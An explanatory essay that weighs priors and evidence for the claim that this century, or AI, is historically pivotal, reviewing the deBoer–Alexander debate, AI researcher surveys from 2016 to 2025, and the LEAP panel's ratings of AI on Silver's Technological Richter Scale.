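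Spread evenly over 10,000 years, that 10% comes to 1 in 1,000 per century. Karnofsky reaches the same figure in a similar way. He considers a prior of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, based on how many centuries humans have existed and might continue to exist, and then one below 1 in 10 million, if civilisation lasts for billions of years. But he thinks there is a 10% chance that people will launch a galactic civilisation within 10,000 years, which again gives about 1 in 1,000 per century. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than the 15–30% he gives the "most important century" claim. So the two men's priors are much closer than their conclusions suggest, and they differ mostly over whether the arguments about AI justify raising the probability by a factor of a hundred or more.

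The prior for transformative AI alone is far higher. Karnofsky cites a report by Open Philanthropy, which he helped run at the time. The report describes a hypothetical person who has been cut off from the world since AI research began in 1956, and who learns once a year how much effort has gone into AI and whether it has succeeded. Success in the next few decades would look unlikely to this person after thousands of years of failure, but not after about 65. The report's best estimate of the probability was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Getting from 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires a Bayes factor of only 8.

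### The temporal Copernican principle

In 2024, the American writer Freddie deBoer brought a simpler version of the objection to a wider audience. In astronomy, the Copernican principle is that human beings do not occupy a privileged place in the universe. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer asks commentators on AI to assume that they do not occupy a privileged time either. He assumes that humanity will exist for 300,000 years, including 50,000 still to come, and that a long life lasts 100 years. He calculates that such a life is "only about .33%" of the whole, and concludes that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within it. He adds that people have every psychological reason to exaggerate the importance of their own time, so they need extraordinary evidence before believing that it is so important.

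Scott Alexander, one of the writers deBoer had criticised by name, replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten with *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He noted that 100 years in 300,000 is 0.033%, not 0.33%. The slip had hurt deBoer's own case, since the correct figure makes the coincidence ten times more remarkable. Alexander's main objection was that calendar time is the wrong thing to count. He distinguished three kinds of event:

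- Asteroid strikes are equally likely in any year, so for them deBoer's method is right.
- Great playwrights are more likely to be alive when more people are. About 7% of everyone ever born is alive now, so that is the chance that the greatest playwright so far is among them.
- Inventions come with technical and economic progress, and a great deal of that has happened recently.

Progress is hard to measure. World output has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime, so two-thirds of all absolute growth has happened since he was born. Alexander prefers to count proportional growth, because a better tractor that adds 100 bushels to 10,000 matters less than the start of farming, which took yields from 10 bushels to 100. Measured that way, about 20% of growth has happened in deBoer's lifetime, or about 15% using a similar measure of productivity. Alexander takes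 15% as the chance that the greatest advance so far falls in a given modern lifetime. There have been two advances on that scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles the figure to about 30% to estimate the chance of another in a lifetime like deBoer's.

These figures are less certain than they look. A tripling of output makes up 20% of all proportional growth only if the economy has tripled five times in total, which means it started at about half a trillion dollars a year. If the count starts with a smaller economy, further back in prehistory, the share falls. Alexander admits to some hand-waving and says his choices could change the results by a factor of two or three. But even a third of 30% would be 300 times deBoer's corrected figure.

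Alexander is least sure about the end of the world. If it came tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes. But he concedes that 7% isn't the chance of it happening, since humanity might last for millions of years and produce trillions more people, which is the future on which MacAskill based his tiny prior.

deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, did not take up the arithmetic and repeated both of his claims: people are likelier to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones, and human psychology makes them think otherwise. He added that, on Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. He also argued that progress has slowed, citing the economist Robert Gordon. An American who travelled from 1910 to 1960 would find plumbing, electricity and refrigerators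 in almost every home, and infant mortality down from about 15% to 2.6%. Someone who travelled from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of the same things.

The slowdown is a good argument against expecting progress to accelerate simply because it always has. Karnofsky accepts that recent growth shows no sign of an explosion, and says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he argues that growth mostly accelerated over the longer run of history, so the steady rates of the last two centuries may be a brief exception. Neither reading of the past settles how AI that could do research would affect growth.

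deBoer's history also causes trouble for his principle. He thinks life changed enormously between about 1870 and 1970. Yet that century, too, was only one of his 3,000. An American in 1900 who followed the temporal Copernican principle would have assumed that nothing special was going on, and on deBoer's own account would have been wrong.

### Chronocentrism

Both deBoer and MacAskill suspect that people overrate their own period. The journalist Tom Standage called this chronocentrism, which he defined as a kind of egotism in which people think their own generation stands "on the very cusp of history" (quoted in Bellemare 2013). The idea is plausible, since the present is vivid, the past is half-forgotten and the future is unknown, but there is little direct evidence for it.

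Bellemare connects it to research on the "end of history" illusion, in which people believe they have changed a lot in the past but will change little in future. Those experiments concerned people's personalities, values and tastes. Someone who misjudges how much their taste in music will change over ten years could still judge the importance of the steam engine correctly.

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues studied whether anyone can tell that an event is historic while it is happening. They used two million declassified diplomatic cables that the US State Department sent between 1973 and 1979, and scored each one for how important it had seemed at the time. According to Penn Engineering's *Duncan Watts on Algorithms for Predicting History*, they compared the cables with a later compendium of the 0.1% that had turned out to matter most.

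Scientific American reports that the cables with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to appear in the compendium than those with the lowest. Most of the scoring errors were false alarms, in which a cable seemed important but later proved not to be. Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, spoke of "a kind of narcissism of the present".

This doesn't quite establish a bias. When only one cable in a thousand turns out to matter, almost any method of picking out the important ones will produce mostly false alarms, even if the people using it aren't biased toward their own time. And if the four points apply to the whole collection, they are a large difference compared with an average of 0.1%. Diplomats were also judging the week's business, not comparing their century with all the others. Risi and colleagues also found support for the opposite mistake: many events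 that people later regard as historic attract little attention at the time.

MacAskill's own example of the bias is Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC. Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". He exaggerated, but he was right that the moment was exceptional. The king conquered the states, and the empire he founded in 221 BC became the model for Chinese government for about two thousand years.

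People may also make the reverse error and assume that life will stay much the same. benarmus quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes on the prosperous Londoner of 1913, who regarded his world as "normal, certain, and permanent" a year before the First World War. This anecdote proves no more than the other, and as with the forecasts of earlier inventions, nobody has counted how often people make each mistake.

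### Working the numbers

Bayes's rule updates a prior by multiplying its odds by the Bayes factor of the evidence. The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. If someone considers 3,000 centuries, as deBoer does, and gives each an equal chance of being the most important, the odds for this one are 1 to 2,999. If the evidence about AI is 300 times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, the Bayes factor is 300 and the odds become 300 to 2,999, a probability of about 9%.

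Someone else might start from 7%, roughly the share of all people ever born who are alive today. The odds are then 7 to 93, and the same evidence raises them to 2,100 to 93, or about 96%. This person ends up nearly certain while the first remains doubtful, although they agree completely about AI.

| Prior | After weak evidence (Bayes factor 3) | After strong evidence (Bayes factor 300) |
|---|---|---|
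| 1 in 100 million | 0.000003% | 0.0003% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 7% | 18% | 96% |

The strength of the evidence matters just as much. MacAskill's concession and Karnofsky's estimate both imply a prior of 1 in 1,000. Starting from that prior, a Bayes factor of 3 raises the probability of the claim to 0.3%, which is consistent with MacAskill's view, while a factor of 300 raises it to 23%, in the middle of Karnofsky's range. No one has a reliable way to tell which factor a set of informal arguments deserves.

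It is also easy to count today's large population twice. Going from 1 in 3,000 to 7% multiplies the odds by about 226, and the only reason for doing so is that so many people are alive now. Someone who starts from 7% therefore can't offer the size of the modern world as further evidence. The two priors also apply to slightly different questions. The 7% compares people alive today only with those who came before, so it suits the claim that this is the most important time so far. It is too high for the claim that this is the most important time ever if many more people are still to come.

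More evidence about AI has appeared since MacAskill and Karnofsky wrote. Employees of the leading AI companies say their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is part of what Karnofsky's third step requires. If the companies are right, that is strong evidence for transformative AI. It is much weaker evidence that this is the most important century, because AI research would be almost as likely to be near automation if AI proved as important as the Industrial Revolution and something more important happened in, say, 2400.

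## What AI researchers said from 2016 to 2025

Karnofsky expected transformative AI this century partly because of a survey of AI researchers. Several teams have run such surveys since 2016. Most asked when machines would match people at work, or whether the outcome would be good, so readers usually have to infer how important the researchers thought AI would be in history. But in 2022, one team asked its colleagues directly whether AI could rival the Industrial Revolution.

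### Early forecasts, 2016 to 2019

AI Impacts ran its first survey in May and June 2016. It contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. It defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast put the chance of such machines arriving within 45 years, or by about 2061, at 50%.

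To get that date, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each person, fitted a curve to each set of three, and averaged the curves. Averaging can hide disagreement. If one researcher is certain that the machines will arrive in year 10 and another is certain that they won't arrive before year 100, the average curve reaches 50% in year 10, a date the second researcher considers impossible. The actual respondents also disagreed widely. Those with a first degree from Asia expected the machines in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected them in 74. Researchers with many citations or long careers gave about the same dates as everyone else.

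The same researchers gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity. The medians were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

Two other surveys soon produced broadly similar dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and gave a 50% chance that they would be able to do 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019. Overall, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all or almost all human tasks by 2060.

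In the 2018 survey, people at HLAI, a conference about human-level AI, expected automation sooner than people at other conferences and were more certain of their dates. People who think human-level AI is far off have less reason to attend a conference about it. The difference shows how much results can depend on who is surveyed.

In the summer of 2018, Pew Research Center and Elon University invited more than 10,000 technology experts, academics and business people to look ahead to 2030. Elon University's *Survey X* (2018) gives the answers of the 979 who took part, only some of whom worked on AI. Asked to choose between two futures, 63% chose the one in which AI would mostly enhance people's abilities and leave most of them better off. The other 37% chose the one in which AI would erode people's autonomy so far that most would be no better off than before.

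The written answers show that people who expected little change had no option of their own. One professor of information science chose the pessimistic answer because he or she predicted "minimal impact" for most people, so the 37% includes that professor along with people who expected AI to serve tyrants. A chief marketing officer called AI another leap forward in the evolution of the species, but worried that it would turn poorer nations into "bigger 'slaves'" of the rich ones. Someone who believes both things considers AI enormously important but is unsure whether to welcome it, and couldn't express that by choosing between better off and no better off.

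### The Industrial Revolution question

In May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, reports whether respondents agreed with a series of statements. One was that the automation of labour by AI "could plausibly lead to economic restructuring and societal changes" this century on "at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution".

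Of those who took a side, 73% agreed, including people who agreed only weakly. The team had told respondents to pick "weakly agree" even if they leaned only slightly that way. The survey offered no neutral answer, but respondents could say that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little.

Because the statement said "could plausibly", a researcher who put the chance at 10% could agree with it, and so could one who put it at 90%. The 73% is therefore the share of researchers who took the comparison seriously, and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Disagreement is more informative, because most of the 27% who disagreed presumably thought a change of this size was not even plausible within 78 years. But the statement covered only changes that come from automating labour, so some may have disagreed because they expected AI to matter mainly through scientific discovery or war.

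People also differ over how big the Industrial Revolution was. Michael and colleagues warn that readers may interpret such reference points differently. Muehlhauser had found the same problem with Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI.

Agreement did not depend on believing in AGI. Using their own definitions of the term, 58% of respondents said AGI should be a significant priority for their field and 42% disagreed. But 23% of all respondents, more than half of those who disagreed, still thought change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible. These researchers apparently thought that fairly ordinary AI might transform the economy if it spread widely enough.

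Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve every important practical problem in language processing. Most of those who accepted the comparison with the Industrial Revolution must therefore have expected new ideas, or thought that AI could transform work without solving all of these problems.

Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and people who described themselves as belonging to an underrepresented minority (53%). Some who disagreed said that the comparison with nuclear war was too strong and that they would have accepted a milder one. Yet 87% of all respondents, including most of those who thought catastrophe plausible, thought that future NLP research would do more good than harm.

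In their 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues also asked language researchers to guess what share of their field would agree with each statement. Respondents knew the field was divided on AGI, and their guesses there were about right. On scaling, the average guess was 47%, nearly three times the true figure. Respondents also underestimated, by more than 15 percentage points, how many researchers thought the field was doing good. Michael and colleagues suspect that a few outspoken people, on social media for example, had distorted respondents' view of the field. People who tell the public what "everyone in AI" believes are probably relying on similar impressions.

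Of the 480 people who finished the survey, Michael and colleagues counted only the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. This was a small sample, about 5% of all who qualified. Some 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers educated in Asia have consistently expected human-level machines sooner than those educated in North America. A more balanced sample might therefore have raised the 73%, although nobody has tested this.

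### Hope and dread in the same answer

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023. For the 2023 round it invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

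As in 2016, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist and divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes for humanity. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

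Among all respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. When AI Impacts asked specifically about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the share rose to between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording.

These questions measure approval, but the way respondents spread probability across the outcomes also indicates how important they think AI will be. A researcher who is sure that AI's long-run effect will be roughly neutral would be as optimistic on average as one who gives 50% to an extremely good outcome and 50% to an extremely bad one. But the first thinks AI will make little difference to humanity's fortunes, while the second thinks it will make nearly all the difference. People who regard a technology as ordinary put most of their probability in the middle. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

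This evidence is indirect and limited. "Some probability" could mean 1%. More seriously, respondents had to assume that machines better than people at everything would exist, and almost anyone would expect such machines to have large effects. A researcher who thought they were two centuries away could have given the same answers as one who expected them in ten years.

AI Impacts came closer to asking about importance when it asked about Good's intelligence explosion. It described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, they would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in less than five years. The median respondent gave an "about even chance" that this was broadly correct. The median researcher put the chance of a dramatic increase in the rate of progress at 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty.

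These medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although researchers' expected date for the machines changed a lot in 2023. Someone with the typical views of 2023 would have given a 50% chance of the machines by 2047 and then an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years, which implies at least a 40% chance of the speed-up by 2077. That is a stronger claim than agreeing that an industrial revolution is plausible, because it gives a probability.

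### Every task or every job

That 40% depends on which question the date came from. AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the years when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
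| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job as well. The date forecast for all jobs should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. AI Impacts had told both groups of respondents to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human matters in itself.

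Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap, but they suggest some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation look harder. Some respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing people, despite the instructions.

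Whatever the cause, a journalist could accurately report from the same survey either that researchers expect machines to surpass people at everything by the middle of this century, or that they don't expect machines to be able to do every job until the next century.

Smaller changes of wording affected the answers too. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely the machines were to exist by certain years, and the other half when that likelihood would reach certain levels. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

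The researchers' answers about extinction were inconsistent. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, but the median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Each question went to a different group, so no individual necessarily made this mistake, but both groups were random samples of the same researchers. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

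The wording stayed the same from 2022 to 2023, so changes over time are more trustworthy than any single forecast date. In fourteen months, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and several rivals had appeared in the meantime. The wider pool of venues does not seem to explain the shift, because researchers from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. The average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome also fell, from 14% to 9%.

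### What worried researchers in 2024

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The main evidence from 2024 is a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), first reported in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported that 54% of the researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% saw more risks. The survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

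The 54% figure doesn't measure how important researchers think AI is, since it would include someone who expects small benefits and even smaller risks. A question about AGI comes slightly closer to measuring this. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, but the team didn't define AGI or give a date, so some of the 51% may have been thinking of the distant future.

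O'Donovan and colleagues give most weight to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, while 5% named hype. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology".

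The 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that 38% or more gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, because people can think an outcome fairly likely without naming it as their greatest worry. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about the fake videos already in circulation.

The 3% for existential risk leaves out related worries that O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately: keeping AI under human control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together the four categories come to at most about 10%, since one answer could fall into several. One researcher, whose answer they filed under jobs, feared "massive unemployment" because this time there might be no way out. That is a worry about a break with all earlier technology, so the case for "normal technology" is weaker than the 3% suggests.

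Researchers' worries differed with their beliefs about AGI. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or control and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not. Although companies stand to gain from hype, their researchers were more likely than those in universities to worry about it, 7% against 4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a separate study in which Bao and others looked directly for mixed feelings among 2,352 AI scientists. The study classed 41% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 0.2% of the scientists were indifferent. This supports reading AI Impacts' results as a sign that researchers see AI as important, and it doesn't rely on asking anyone to imagine machines that surpass people at everything.

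The share of experts with a favourable view of AI's long-term impact varies between studies. Pew's 2024 survey of American experts found 56%, while *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found only 33% among people who work on AI and language technology. The public was also less favourable in the newer study, at 10% compared with 17% in Pew's. In both studies, experts were about 3.3 times as likely as the public to be favourable. This suggests that the wording, the date or the way of finding people lowered both groups' answers, rather than the choice of experts.

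### Did the worried answer more often?

The AI Impacts surveys have drawn more criticism than the others, mainly because newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of human extinction. One objection is that people who fear AI were more likely to take part. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 responded. If all the others had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the true share putting it at 10% or more would be under 6% instead of 38%.

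Nobody believes anything that extreme, but the arithmetic shows why nonrespondents matter. Katja Grace answered the critics in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit because they found the questions silly. Women were a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers educated in Asia also responded less, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate lowered the survey's estimates of extinction risk.

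Grace's best check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a view on the subject. They gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

This makes it hard to argue that campaigners produced the 5%. But if researchers who can hardly remember thinking about the matter give the same number as those who have studied it, their knowledge of AI may have little to do with the number. It could be what people write when they consider something unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

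Grace in turn criticised the UCL survey, which had a lower response rate and, as far as she could see, no reported attempt to measure who had not responded. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond to their survey.

### Loaded questions and forecasting skill

Other critics think the questions pushed people towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, objected that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, an assumption that not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems.

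Dietterich's objection applies to the question about five outcomes, but two of the three questions about extinction contained no assumption, and their medians were also 5%. Van Erven's point about mechanisms is stronger. The one wording that named a mechanism, loss of control, doubled the median, so the answers depend on what the question brings to mind.

Some researchers also suspect that funding influenced the surveys, because Open Philanthropy helped fund AI Impacts. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of it went to paying respondents. Funding can't explain the answers thousands of researchers gave anonymously, but it could help explain why they were asked several questions about extinction and none comparing AI with electricity or the printing press. LEAP's organisers later put that comparison to a broader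 panel.

The hardest objection to answer is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects. Grace and colleagues concede in their paper that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and they point out that when answers differ so much, few can be close to the truth. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*, reported that Grace regarded such forecasts as only weak evidence.

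Researchers' forecasts so far seem to have been too optimistic about some tasks and too cautious about others. In 2016 they expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but students were already handing in essays written by ChatGPT in early 2023. Yet of eighteen tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, researchers gave later dates for fifteen in 2023.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. When the experimenters first gave examples of the odds of other rare events, the estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates might change less, but no one has tried the experiment on them.

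## How an expert panel rated AI against electricity and the printing press, 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP's organisers asked their panel to rank AI among earlier inventions. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver set out in his book *On the Edge* (2024).

### Silver's scale and LEAP's version

Silver modelled his scale on the one the physicist Charles Richter devised for earthquakes in 1935. Each level represents ten times the impact of the level below, and inventions at each level are about ten times rarer. The lowest levels are for ideas that barely spread. A slightly better way to brine a chicken, known only to the inventor's family, is a 2. At level 5, an invention sells well and matters within its own category, like the leading brand of windscreen wipers.

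The levels that matter for AI start at about 6. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Silver's definitions at length. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording that LEAP's panelists saw.

| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples | LEAP's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) | Video recorder |
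| 7 | Technology of the decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century, disrupting all of society | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium, changing the course of history | Fire, the wheel, farming, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Farming, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
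| 10 | Start of a new epoch, altering the fate of the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species, or AI taking that position from them | The rise of humans |

The two sets of examples differ enough to affect the answers. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as the internet would choose level 8 on Silver's scale but might choose level 7 on LEAP's, which omits the internet and lists social media at level 7. Murphy and colleagues describe level 9 in their summary as "like the printing press or the Industrial Revolution", but the question did not mention the printing press. It also described the scale only as "roughly logarithmic", without specifying that each step meant a factor of ten.

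Mowshowitz likes the scale but disputes some of Silver's placements. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, which Mowshowitz thinks is absurd. He cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, while all cryptocurrencies together had a nominal value of about $2 trillion. He would give the blockchain a low 6 at best. He also thinks Silver underrates credit cards, because easy payment is useful almost everywhere. When he polled people on the examples at level 8, electricity easily beat the car and the internet.

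Ordinary Americans would probably disagree with Silver about electricity too. He puts the wheel one level above it, but electricity easily beat the wheel in both of Gallup's polls on the greatest invention. For many people, "as important as electricity" is the highest praise a technology can get, but Silver's scale has two levels above it.

The factor of ten is also hard to take literally. It would make electricity worth only between a hundred and a thousand times as much as the Post-it note, and farming at most a hundred thousand times as much as a leading brand of windscreen wipers. These ratios seem far too low, so at least some steps on the scale must be larger than tenfold. The levels work better as a ranking with memorable examples than as a measurement.

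### Who answered

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters answered the same questions. The organisers wanted experts a government might consult, so they approached heavily cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and staff of prominent think tanks. Twelve panelists had appeared on Time's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

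Of the 4,013 people in the organisers' expanded sampling lists, 280 (7%) took part. Others joined after a colleague recommended them. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 28% of the panel, compared with 14% of those first invited. The share from the top AI laboratories was 8%, compared with 18% of those first invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed, so these differences probably had little effect on them. But weighting can't correct for traits the organisers didn't measure. For example, people excited by AI may have been more willing to answer questions about it every month.

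The public sample is further from random. Most of its members had joined the institute's earlier projects through an online platform and worked hard on them. Weighting made the sample resemble the US population in traits such as age, income and party, but its members are probably more patient and more interested in forecasting than most Americans.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and most questions also carry prizes for accuracy. The Richter question has no accuracy prize because the organisers consider it "inherently subjective" and will never declare an answer correct. They instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

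### The first ratings, summer 2025

Panelists estimated how much AI would have affected society by the end of 2040 by dividing 100% probability among levels 5 to 10. On average, the experts gave a 63% chance to level 8 or higher, and the public gave 43%. For level 9 or higher, the experts gave 32% and the public gave 22%. The superforecasters fell between the two groups.

The experts thought AI was most likely to reach level 8, making it a technology like electricity. They gave a 16% chance to level 6 or lower, which would make AI no more important than the video recorder. The public was more cautious, but still saw a better than one-in-five chance that AI would rank with farming or the Industrial Revolution within about fifteen years.

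The experts' 32% is far higher than Silver's frequencies imply. If a level 9 technology comes along once in a thousand years, the chance of one arriving in any given fifteen years is about 1.5%. Raising that to 32% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 31. Anyone who agrees with Scott Alexander that great inventions cluster in periods of fast progress would start from a higher prior and need weaker evidence.

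Level 9 is also the level closest to transformative AI, since both definitions mention the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In 2021 Karnofsky estimated a little over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 17% for 2040, roughly half the probability LEAP's experts gave to level 9 or higher. But the experts may have been picturing a smaller change, since LEAP's wording listed the wheel alongside the Industrial Revolution.

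Murphy and colleagues found little sign that experts' forecasts differed by field. They compared each pair of fields on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This counts against the common belief that economists are more sceptical about AI than company staff. It is weaker evidence about the companies that make the boldest claims, because only 20 panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and real differences are hard to detect in small groups.

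### What the panelists argued about

Panelists who gave high ratings mostly argued that AI supplies intelligence, rather than physical power as the steam engine did, and that intelligence can help with every problem, including how to build a better machine. One expert thought AI might do for thinking what the printing press did for information. Another argued that the Industrial Revolution helped bring about capitalism, and that a technology able to replace most human labour might force societies into a different economic system, which would put that technology at level 9.

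Few of those who gave low ratings answered this directly. They mainly argued that an economy needs much besides AI. If AI speeds up one stage of production, the next stage becomes the constraint, much as a sudden boom in shipping would make a blockage in the Suez Canal far more expensive. One expert suspected there were thousands of such bottlenecks, perhaps millions, which nobody would notice until the work around them sped up. Others named shortages of energy and chips. One asked what the average citizen would buy from AI apart from better games and cheaper goods.

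The two sides could agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about how much it will have changed by 2040. Several low raters pointed out that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, and that the internet needed 25 to 30 years to change people's lives. 2040 is only 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. High raters replied that people are taking up AI much faster than they took up earlier technologies. That's a fair point about use, but factories bought electric motors long before they gained much from them, which supports the low raters.

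Some of the disagreement was about AI's current level. Many high raters thought AI had already reached level 7 by the summer of 2025, because doctors used it to read scans and programmers used it to write software. A few argued for level 8, citing its effects on energy planning, education and relations between states. Low raters often put current AI at 5 or 6 and saw it as an extension of the internet, a kind of super-powered search engine. Since ratings of the same technology in the same year differed by two or three levels, part of the spread in the forecasts must come from different readings of the scale, and better knowledge of the future wouldn't remove it.

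### The second ratings, spring 2026

Nine months later the Forecasting Research Institute put the question again, and the experts and superforecasters had moved up.

| Group | Level 8, 2026 | Level 9, 2026 | Level 10, 2026 | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | – | – | – | 7.18 | 7.25 |

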